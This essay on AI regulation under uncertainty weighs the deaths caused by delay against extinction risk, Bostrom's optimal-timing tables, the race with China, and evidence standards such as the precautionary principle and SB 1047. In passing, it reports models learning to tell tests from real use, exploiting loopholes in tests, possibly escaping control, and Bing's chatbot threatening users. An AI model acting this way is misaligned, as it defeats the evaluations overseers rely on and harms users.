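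Data protection is closer to AI, and the evidence there is less comforting. In 2022 Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and cut the arrival of new ones by half. Some of the missing apps may have misused people's data, in which case the law worked, but with so many missing, there must have been some that people would have liked.

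The European law applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student who has written an app, while a law on frontier AI would apply to perhaps a dozen large companies. The app study is therefore a good reason to worry about broad laws like Colorado's, but a weaker reason to worry about a testing requirement for the largest models. Senators who want to keep the cost of rules down should care a great deal about the threshold that determines which companies a law covers.

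### What a year's delay costs

Anthropic recently gave a small example of slower development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

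According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because although it rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, index funds had to buy the stock that day. A company's lost revenue is a small part of the harm that slower development might do, and the greater harm falls on people who need something that advanced AI could provide.

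Suppose, on the most generous assumption, that AI would end all deaths, including those from ageing and accidents, as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean about 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. But if AI might also kill everyone, each percentage point of that risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

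The break-even point is somewhat lower when the risk is high, because the AI would otherwise have killed some of the people who die waiting for it. If the risk is around 50 per cent, cutting it by about 0.35 percentage points is enough to break even.

Whether a delay achieves this depends on how dangerous AI is and what people do with the time. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, a 20 per cent risk falls by 2 points and the delay is easily worthwhile, but a 5 per cent risk falls by only half a point, which isn't enough. If the risk is 1 per cent, even removing half of it would not justify a year's wait. Two people with the same values and the same faith in safety research can therefore disagree about a pause because one thinks AI is four times as dangerous as the other does.

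On the same assumptions, a six-week delay in the arrival of this AI would lead to about 7 million more deaths, and would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. Anthropic's postponement probably leads to far fewer deaths because its rivals are still training models, but for the same reason it probably improves safety less than a six-week delay by everyone would.

### Bostrom's operation

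The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence with a 2014 book. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and often answers "soon".

Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette with humanity, the comparison critics of AI companies like to make. The patient may die during the operation, but he will die fairly soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence is not safe either.

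Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine improved much less and people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

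This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows a selection of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for different levels of risk today and different rates of safety progress.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
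| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of its size | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more people than die during that year. If research achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The wait is longest when the risk is high and progress is steady but slow. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait ends when the risk reaches about 19 per cent, which most people would still find terrifying.

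In a more realistic version, nobody can launch superintelligence yet and the speed of safety progress varies over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one example, he supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the following year, then more slowly. In that case it is often best to develop the system quickly, then hold it back for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

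That plan requires a company to pause just when its product is most valuable and its rivals are close behind. The company must also keep the system secure from theft and under its control during the pause. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The waiting times in the table are also too short for most of the interesting cases, because Bostrom overstates the harm of a brief delay. He assumes that one in 40 people (2.5 per cent) dies every year, so that people have 40 years left on average. The real figure is about 0.7 per cent, because much of the world's population is young and will die later. If we put real death rates into his formula and let them rise as people age, the eight-month wait for a 20 per cent risk becomes roughly ten years.

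There are moral objections too. The heart patient chooses his own operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion people without asking them. Bostrom notes that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so giving priority to the worst off is a reason to hurry. A healthy 25-year-old has more reason to wait. Any launch date will therefore favor some people at the expense of others.

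Bostrom's simplest formula would also give the same answer if AI were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept that, because we care about more than life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads the paper as an argument for it. The paper's table supports that reading, but Bostrom's recommendation of a pause before release fits it less well.

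### When future people count

All these results count only people alive now, and Bostrom says other factors would have to be considered before deciding what is best overall. Including future people changes the answer greatly, because extinction would prevent their lives, while a delay would only change when they begin.

In the simple calculation, suppose that ten people will live in the future for every person alive today if humanity survives. Extinction then means the loss of eleven times as many lives, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. With trillions of future people, almost any reduction would justify the wait. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays in developing technology could be best if they made extinction less likely. People who distrust calculations with trillions of hypothetical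 lives can count just a few generations of descendants, and delay will still look much easier to justify.

Waiting also carries some risk for humanity as a whole, because a war or a plague might destroy it first. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes and safety progress of 10 per cent a year. On those numbers, humanity should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent. But most people, according to the essay, care more about their own survival. Someone with a one-in-40 chance of dying each year would launch once the risk had fallen to about 20 per cent, close to the figure in Bostrom's model. If the people running AI companies think this way, they will accept far more risk than is best for humanity, even if they calculate correctly.

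Delay would also do less harm if AI brought smaller benefits. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million preventable deaths instead of 60 million, and the break-even point for people alive today would again be about 0.07 points. Bostrom says that with AI just short of the most advanced kind, even a brilliant new drug would have to go through clinical trials and reach patients.

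The harm done by waiting for superintelligence also depends on what weaker AI can do. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence. Waiting another 50 years for it would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. His argument, like the medical side of Jones's models, is weakest if today's kind of AI proves very good at medicine. A policy that slowed the most dangerous models while helping hospitals use existing ones would avoid some of the harm he describes.

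### The lead over China

The China objection is that if America slowed its AI development, China would keep going and take the lead. Its main premise comes from Amodei, even though he favours pacing. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States alone slowed down for a year, it could lose its entire lead.

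Losing the lead in AI to China might matter enormously, because advanced AI could give one country's armed forces a decisive advantage. A model that designs its successors might also turn a lead of a few months into one that no other country could close. An authoritarian government could then dictate terms to every other country. If the United States slowed down alone, it might not even prevent a catastrophe, since a Chinese model could escape control as easily as an American one. In that case, Americans would have given up their lead and the new medicines that faster development could bring, and gained very little safety.

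The objection is much weaker against rules that barely slow development. For example, requiring a company to report a break-in does not help China build a better model.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but denies that deregulation would help anyone win it. He thinks deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country more secure, and he argues that it does none of these.

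He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Because software spreads quickly, a country that abandons its safeguards gains a brief advantage but creates a lasting danger. He expects the harm to security to grow over time, as unregulated AI first helps hostile states spread disinformation, then helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually produces systems that nobody can control. If each country deregulates because the others might, all of them end up less safe.

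Abiri is persuasive about ordinary commercial leads, and Amodei's figure supports him. But a short lead is also easy to lose, and whether losing it matters depends on what the leader could do with those few months. The gap Abiri cites closed while people were still doing most of the research, so it is weak evidence about a world in which AI improves itself, where a six-month lead might be decisive.

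Winning would be worthwhile, however, only if the winner could control what it had built. If Christiano is right that companies rushing to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it, America would probably gain nothing by building it first. The China objection is strongest for people who think superintelligence will be both immensely powerful and fairly easy to control.

Christiano also thinks that American companies may lose their lead even if they hurry. According to Zvi's notes on Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he warned that China would steal the model if companies raced ahead without better security. Poor security also makes a slowdown more dangerous, because a powerful model may leak while a company is holding it back. Both sides of this argument therefore have a reason to want better security. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive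 models on isolated computers to make theft harder.

How much a company would lose by pausing alone also depends on the terms of the pause. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports a global pause but argues against safety-minded companies stopping regardless of what others do. Without a global pause, he wants such a company to use its lead at the last moment, when it can do safety research with AI on the verge of superintelligence. Stopping early would waste that chance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop for a limited time, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. That would limit the loss to a few months of its lead. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies are not used to acting on such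 evidence.

Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, objects that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. This objection is about whether competition excuses a company, and it can be true even if stopping is expensive.

### A pause that might never end

All the calculations so far assume that people can end a pause when they choose. A writer using the name wolajacy (2026) doubts this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November. The writer argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that "now may be the best chance we'll ever get".

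The argument is that progress in AI comes from Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, and from rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause frightened investors away, they might not return when it ended. Progress would then rely on slow improvements in chips alone, and the pause would turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress.

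A vote for a one-year pause in AI development may lead to a far longer one, which could completely change the calculation. If the pause lasted 30 years, roughly a quarter of the people alive today would die before it ended. Assuming that AI would end all deaths, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today.

Katja Grace (2026), who led the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, had taken the opposite view on 10 November in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. She also thinks AI is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about something so useful. She compares someone who worries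 about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

Grace is right that the two mistakes differ hugely in size, since extinction would kill more than 130 times as many people as die in a year. But those 60 million yearly deaths are not minuscule if AI would prevent them, and the likelihood of each mistake matters too. A rule that delayed such an AI by a year and had a one-in-200 chance of preventing extinction would, on average, lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. Her argument is strong for people who think the danger is substantial and that the rule would reduce it. It doesn't support a law on hiring algorithms, where extinction isn't at stake, and CCIA and Cato mostly complain about laws of that sort.

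The history of nuclear power partly supports both of their views on whether AI would restart. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although the technology worked and people still wanted electricity. This was partly because of high costs and weak demand, along with fear and regulation. A useful technology can therefore stall for a generation, but nobody forgot how to build reactors, and construction did resume. If Moore's law keeps making computing power cheaper, the investment needed to restart AI will also fall every year, which makes wolajacy's worst fear, a permanent winter, much less plausible than a long one.

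Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, also deny that the choice is now or never. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a reply to readers, they write that it would be a "great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter minds, and that the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly. Bostrom points out that the treaty they propose has no end date. If wolajacy is even partly right about investors, that is a serious flaw, because nobody will finance data centres for use after a ban that may never end. A fixed waiting period would give investors a date to plan for, but the danger might not have passed by then.

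## How much evidence a rule should need

Premise 4 is that the evidence at hand is enough to justify acting now. Whether that is true depends on the action. The senator needs far less evidence to justify requiring companies to report accidents than to justify forbidding them to train a model. Yet people on both sides often argue as if "regulating AI" had a single standard of proof.

### The evidence dilemma

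*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy.

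The evidence is much better for harms AI already causes than for dangers that depend on future models. Criminals use AI for fraud, fake intimate images and cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For the future dangers, researchers have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. That conclusion used only evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't account for this year's incidents.

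The evidence on whether AI could help people make biological weapons is inconclusive. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. When evidence is inconclusive, legislators can likewise choose measures short of a ban.

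### Two versions of precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding under scientific uncertainty. Governments adopted a weak form in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Principle 15 rules out that excuse for inaction but doesn't require action, so a government can accept it and still reject a measure because it costs too much.

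A strong form of the precautionary principle, such as the one a group of scientists and environmentalists issued in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity rather than on the public. Under this principle, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, or perhaps before training it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some existing policies ask developers for evidence of safety before release, while others require safeguards only when new evidence of a risk appears.

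Drug companies already bear this burden, but a trial can test a drug for its defined use. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model will never do anything terrible, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban.

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe, some patients avoid side effects and others die without it. Approving and withholding the drug are both risky, so a principle against taking unproven risks prohibits both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Applied to AI, it would require the senator to stop the training run, because the model might escape control, and also to let the run proceed, because stopping it might lead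 to deaths that the model would have prevented.

The usual reply is to limit the principle to catastrophic and irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself accepts a version of this. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, proposed conditions for applying the principle. On his account, we should choose the option with the least bad worst case when we have no reliable probabilities, when we care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could end in a result nobody could accept. The threat must also be realistic, which excludes threats such as an alien invasion.

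Advanced AI easily meets some of these conditions, since the probabilities are unreliable and extinction is unacceptable. It is less clear that people care little about the possible gains, because cures count for a lot in Jones's models even when extra wealth does not. The cautious option may also end in catastrophe, for instance if a long halt let an authoritarian state gain a decisive military advantage. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a long halt much less clearly than it supports measures that leave medical research and the American lead mostly intact.

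### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from large AI models. It would have required safeguards from the models' developers and from companies supplying their computing power, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. According to Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, its main effect would have been to require any company spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols.

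Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Some of his reasons had little to do with the strength of the evidence, and he could have given them even if the danger had been certain. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

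But Newsom also wanted more evidence. He wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that he would not settle for one that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He still agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped craft it, and he rejected the suggestion that it had no empirical basis. He also mocked the idea that the risks were urgent but the state must move with caution. However, someone can consistently believe that a danger is urgent and that a particular remedy is wrong. It is harder to see how a trajectory analysis could have shown that a published safety plan was a bad idea. If AI had stopped improving, the plan would have been unnecessary but nearly harmless. The evidence mattered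 more for SB 1047's other requirements, which included outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

Newsom did seek the analysis, turning to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In June 2025 their group recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed California's transparency law exactly a year after the veto. It kept the vetoed bill's published safety plans but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

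Newsom's veto was therefore a reasoned decision to wait. He named the evidence he wanted, obtained it and acted on it. As far as anyone knows, California lost little by waiting a year, though he could not have been sure of that in 2024.

### The case against acting on speculation

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more careful case for a high standard of evidence. They share the earlier doubts about risk estimates, but their main argument is about legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Anyone who wants to restrict AI development must therefore justify the estimate behind the restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has. They want governments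 to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. Their argument about legitimacy has a similar weakness. A government that lets a company train a dangerous model makes everyone depend on the company's belief that the model is safe enough, which reasonable people can also reject. To answer this objection, Narayanan and Kapoor must hold that it is worse for the state to restrict someone than to leave others exposed to the risks he creates. Many people would agree if the risk came from a large dog, but few would if it came from dynamite stored in a block of flats.

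In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly and stayed under human control. They call a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because we cannot determine now, by observation, whether one will happen.

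Comparing AI to an asteroid that might hit Earth is a good argument for research, but watching an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit us. Researchers can study today's models fairly safely, but the only conclusive way to learn whether people can control a superintelligence may be to build one, which would create the risk they are trying to assess.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies would notice a badly behaved system long before trusting it with anything important. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This safeguard works only if the robot behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can inspect a model's internal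 workings, and they may be right that deception is an engineering problem, but engineers have not yet solved it.

They still favour incident reporting, transparency, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. They oppose licences for powerful models and bans on publishing weights because they think these would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society badly prepared when the restrictions failed. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

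### Evidence as an excuse for delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. AI companies know the most about their models and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also fund much of the academic research. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta, and that the article did not list those ties.

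A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

Casper and colleagues compare the AI debate to earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. They print three similar-sounding quotations with the subject removed and invite readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a cancer doctor talking to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer opposing climate action in 1990, and Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues criticising SB 1047 in 2024.

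But a call for more evidence can be reasonable in one case and dishonest in another. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and researchers had compared large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted much of the damage before it happened. But they had measurements of rising carbon dioxide and a physical theory they could use to estimate roughly how much warming to expect, and there is no such theory for loss of control of AI.

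Another difference is that tobacco companies denied their product was dangerous, while several heads of AI companies say publicly that theirs might be. The comparison is strongest on access to evidence. Tobacco companies kept damaging research to themselves, and outsiders still depend on what AI companies agree to show them.

Governments have also sometimes worried too much. In the 1990s, the American government feared that criminals would communicate in secret, so it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The government eventually relented, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The tobacco and encryption cases suggest that we can learn little from a call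 for more evidence without knowing what evidence there is and what the proposed rule would do.

Casper and colleagues accept the second half of this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They think a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce evidence.

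Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Companies would register frontier models, assess their risks, pay outsiders to do the same, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records might later help somebody sue them. If the law requires the documents, leaving dangers unrecorded no longer protects the company. When Casper and colleagues checked in February 2025, the United States had adopted one of the 15 measures, a government AI institute, and the European Union had adopted nine.

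Casper and colleagues call the harm from unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with AI's risks. That is fair for registering a model but too hasty for outside risk assessments, which take scarce experts' time. Companies also worry that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the documents persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not be protected from information.

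Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures, and they too recommend "evidence-seeking policies". The two camps disagree mainly about licences, bans and other limits on development.

### A scale of evidence

Suppose an AI accident will do $100 billion of damage if a certain fear is justified and nobody acts. A reporting rule costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of the damage, because companies would learn from each other's near misses. The rule is worth having if the chance that the fear is justified exceeds 0.5 per cent ($50 million divided by $10 billion). A pause that costs $60 billion and prevents the whole accident is worth having only if that chance exceeds 60 per cent.

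These figures are invented, but the method is general. The minimum chance needed to justify a measure is its cost divided by the loss it would avert if the fear proved correct. A measure that is justified by a small chance may still not be enough, since the reporting rule would leave nine tenths of the damage. If the feared loss is ruin, even a small chance of it may justify a costly pause, which is why people who want a pause rely so heavily on premise 1.

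Real measures rarely come with reliable figures, so the table below is a matter of judgement.

| Measure | What it costs if the fear proves wrong | What evidence would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Paperwork, and officials' time spent on trivial reports | A plausible route to serious harm, and reason to think companies might keep failures quiet |
| Outside tests, with no power to block release | Some delay, and the time of scarce experts | Dangerous abilities or behaviour in existing models |
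| Government approval before release | Later products, less competition and overcautious officials | Serious failures that companies' own safeguards did not stop, and tests that can tell safe models from dangerous ones |
| A pause of fixed length | Later cures, and perhaps part of the lead over China | Good reason to expect irreversible harm soon, and a plan for using the time |
| A ban with no end date | Possibly enormous benefits, and close policing of computing | Strong evidence that nobody could control the system and that milder measures would fail |

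Congress once chose a milder measure for this reason. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label and further study. By 2000 scientists had concluded that the finding did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label. The mistaken warning had reduced manufacturers' sales somewhat and worried some consumers, but diabetics had still been able to buy saccharin.

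Kapoor and Narayanan propose a similar scale in their 2026 essay. They want stronger justification for measures that restrict conduct because of anticipated harm, burden people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. A president who used emergency powers to ban the publication of model weights would do all three. Their concern about burdening the wrong people makes sense when a criminal misuses a model, since the company did not commit the crime. It is much weaker when a company loses control of its own model.

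Different policies also need different kinds of evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that governments can adjust employment policy as they observe job losses, but should base safety measures on what AI can now do. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Preparing to restrict AI is much easier to justify on weak evidence than restricting it, just as preparing for a war is much easier to justify than starting one.

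### What the evidence of 2026 changed

A law requiring companies to contain their tests securely would address a kind of harm that has already occurred, in the Hugging Face break-in, so even Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to regulating based on anticipated harms would not apply to it. The case for mandatory reporting is stronger still, because LawAI has doubts about whether existing state laws covered the break-in.

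AI's capabilities have also grown. According to Bengio and colleagues, at the end of 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. AI can now complete many of the freelance jobs in the test Christiano cited, and those jobs take people far longer. The two tests measure different things, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. But the judgement that AI lacks the capabilities to escape control is now a year old, and legislators should not rely on it without a new assessment.

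The break-in is much weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because it happened while safeguards were weakened and better security might have prevented it. A fixed pause is easier to defend than it was a year ago, mainly because AI is improving so quickly, but much of the argument for it still depends on expert judgement and on company data that outsiders cannot check.

This year's events have increased support for the senator's testing bill but also made it harder to write. The break-in is a good reason for outsiders to examine both the models and the conditions in which companies test them. But if models can recognise a test and behave better during it, passing is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. A law that treated a pass as proof of safety would give the public the false sense of security that worried Newsom in 2024.

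## Acting while still learning

The senator doesn't have to settle everything in one vote. She could pass a reporting rule this year, read the reports, and then decide whether to require licences or limit training. Whether that is sensible depends on what she learns in the meantime and whether she can still act on it.

### What an open choice is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied choices that people can't undo but will later understand better. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. Suppose a dam would earn 10, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the valley it would flood contains a medicinal plant worth 30. The expected loss is 9, so building the dam at once gains 1 on average. If a year's survey would reveal whether the plant is there, waiting for the result and building only if it isn't gains 7 on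 average.

Waiting is therefore better unless the delay costs them more than 6. That 6 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for people who don't mind taking risks. Henry showed that planners who treat an uncertain outcome as if its average were certain make irreversible choices too often.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument because they disagree about what the dam stands for. For people who worry about bad laws, it is the statute. Agencies hire staff, companies reorganise around the rules, and firms that move abroad may not come back, so they say Congress should wait until it knows what it is regulating. People who worry about losing control of AI think the dam is the model, and want companies to wait before building it.

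Each has a point, but regulating and building are not equally hard to reverse. Congress can repeal a law, though it took more than 20 years to repeal the warning label requirement for saccharin. Nobody can recall a model's published weights, and perhaps nobody could regain control of a superintelligence. For the most dangerous models, then, option value is a better argument for waiting to build than for waiting to regulate. For a hospital's scheduling software, it probably favours waiting to regulate, because the hospital can stop using a bad product. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die while waiting for a cure.

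### Wait, prepare or act

Suppose a strict rule on AI costs 10. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI proves dangerous. If it does, it causes 100 of damage unless the rule prevents it. If the senator acts now, the cost is 10 whether or not AI proves dangerous.

If she waits, she finds out whether AI is dangerous. Four times out of five it isn't, and she pays nothing. Otherwise she passes the rule then, and it still works unless the window for governing AI has closed, which happens with probability q. The expected cost of waiting is

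0.2 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 100] = 2 + 18q.

She could also spend 1 on preparation, such as hiring testers and drafting the rule. If this halves q, the expected cost is 3 + 9q.

| Chance that the window closes (q) | Wait | Prepare | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 3.45 | 10 |
| 40% | 9.2 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 18.2 | 11.1 | 10 |

Waiting is best when q is below 1/9, preparing is best when q is between 1/9 and 7/9, and acting at once is best when q is above 7/9. If she couldn't prepare, she should act at once whenever q is above 4/9. Preparing therefore lets her hold off on the strict rule when q is between 4/9 and 7/9, where simply waiting would be too risky.

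The numbers are invented, and changing them moves the thresholds a lot. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 100, she should prepare once q exceeds about 1 per cent and act at once above about 7 per cent, which is why people who fear ruin are so unwilling to wait. If the damage is still 100 but the chance of danger is only 5 per cent, acting at once is never the best choice, because the rule costs more than the damage it would prevent on average.

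Acting now also looks better if she can undo it. Suppose half the cost of the rule comes after she learns whether AI is safe, and she can avoid that half by repealing the rule if it is. Acting now then costs 6 on average instead of 10, and it becomes the best choice whenever q is above 1/3. An expiry date could have this effect if Congress lets the rule expire.

Preparation would also never be worth choosing if it reduced q by only a tenth. The example assumes that AI does no damage while she waits, that the rule prevents all the damage if she passes it in time, and that waiting reveals the whole truth. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a year could easily pass without anyone learning whether people can control a superintelligence.

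### How people learn about the danger

Two economic models reach nearly opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about learning.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that a new technology raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't go back to the old technology. People learn about the danger over time, no matter how much they use the technology, and grow more confident as long as nothing goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that would bring faster growth should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't bear all the damage they cause will adopt it too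 fast.

Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI, so waiting teaches them very little. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can stop using AI when it proves harmful. With faster adoption, problems appear sooner and regulators can respond to them.

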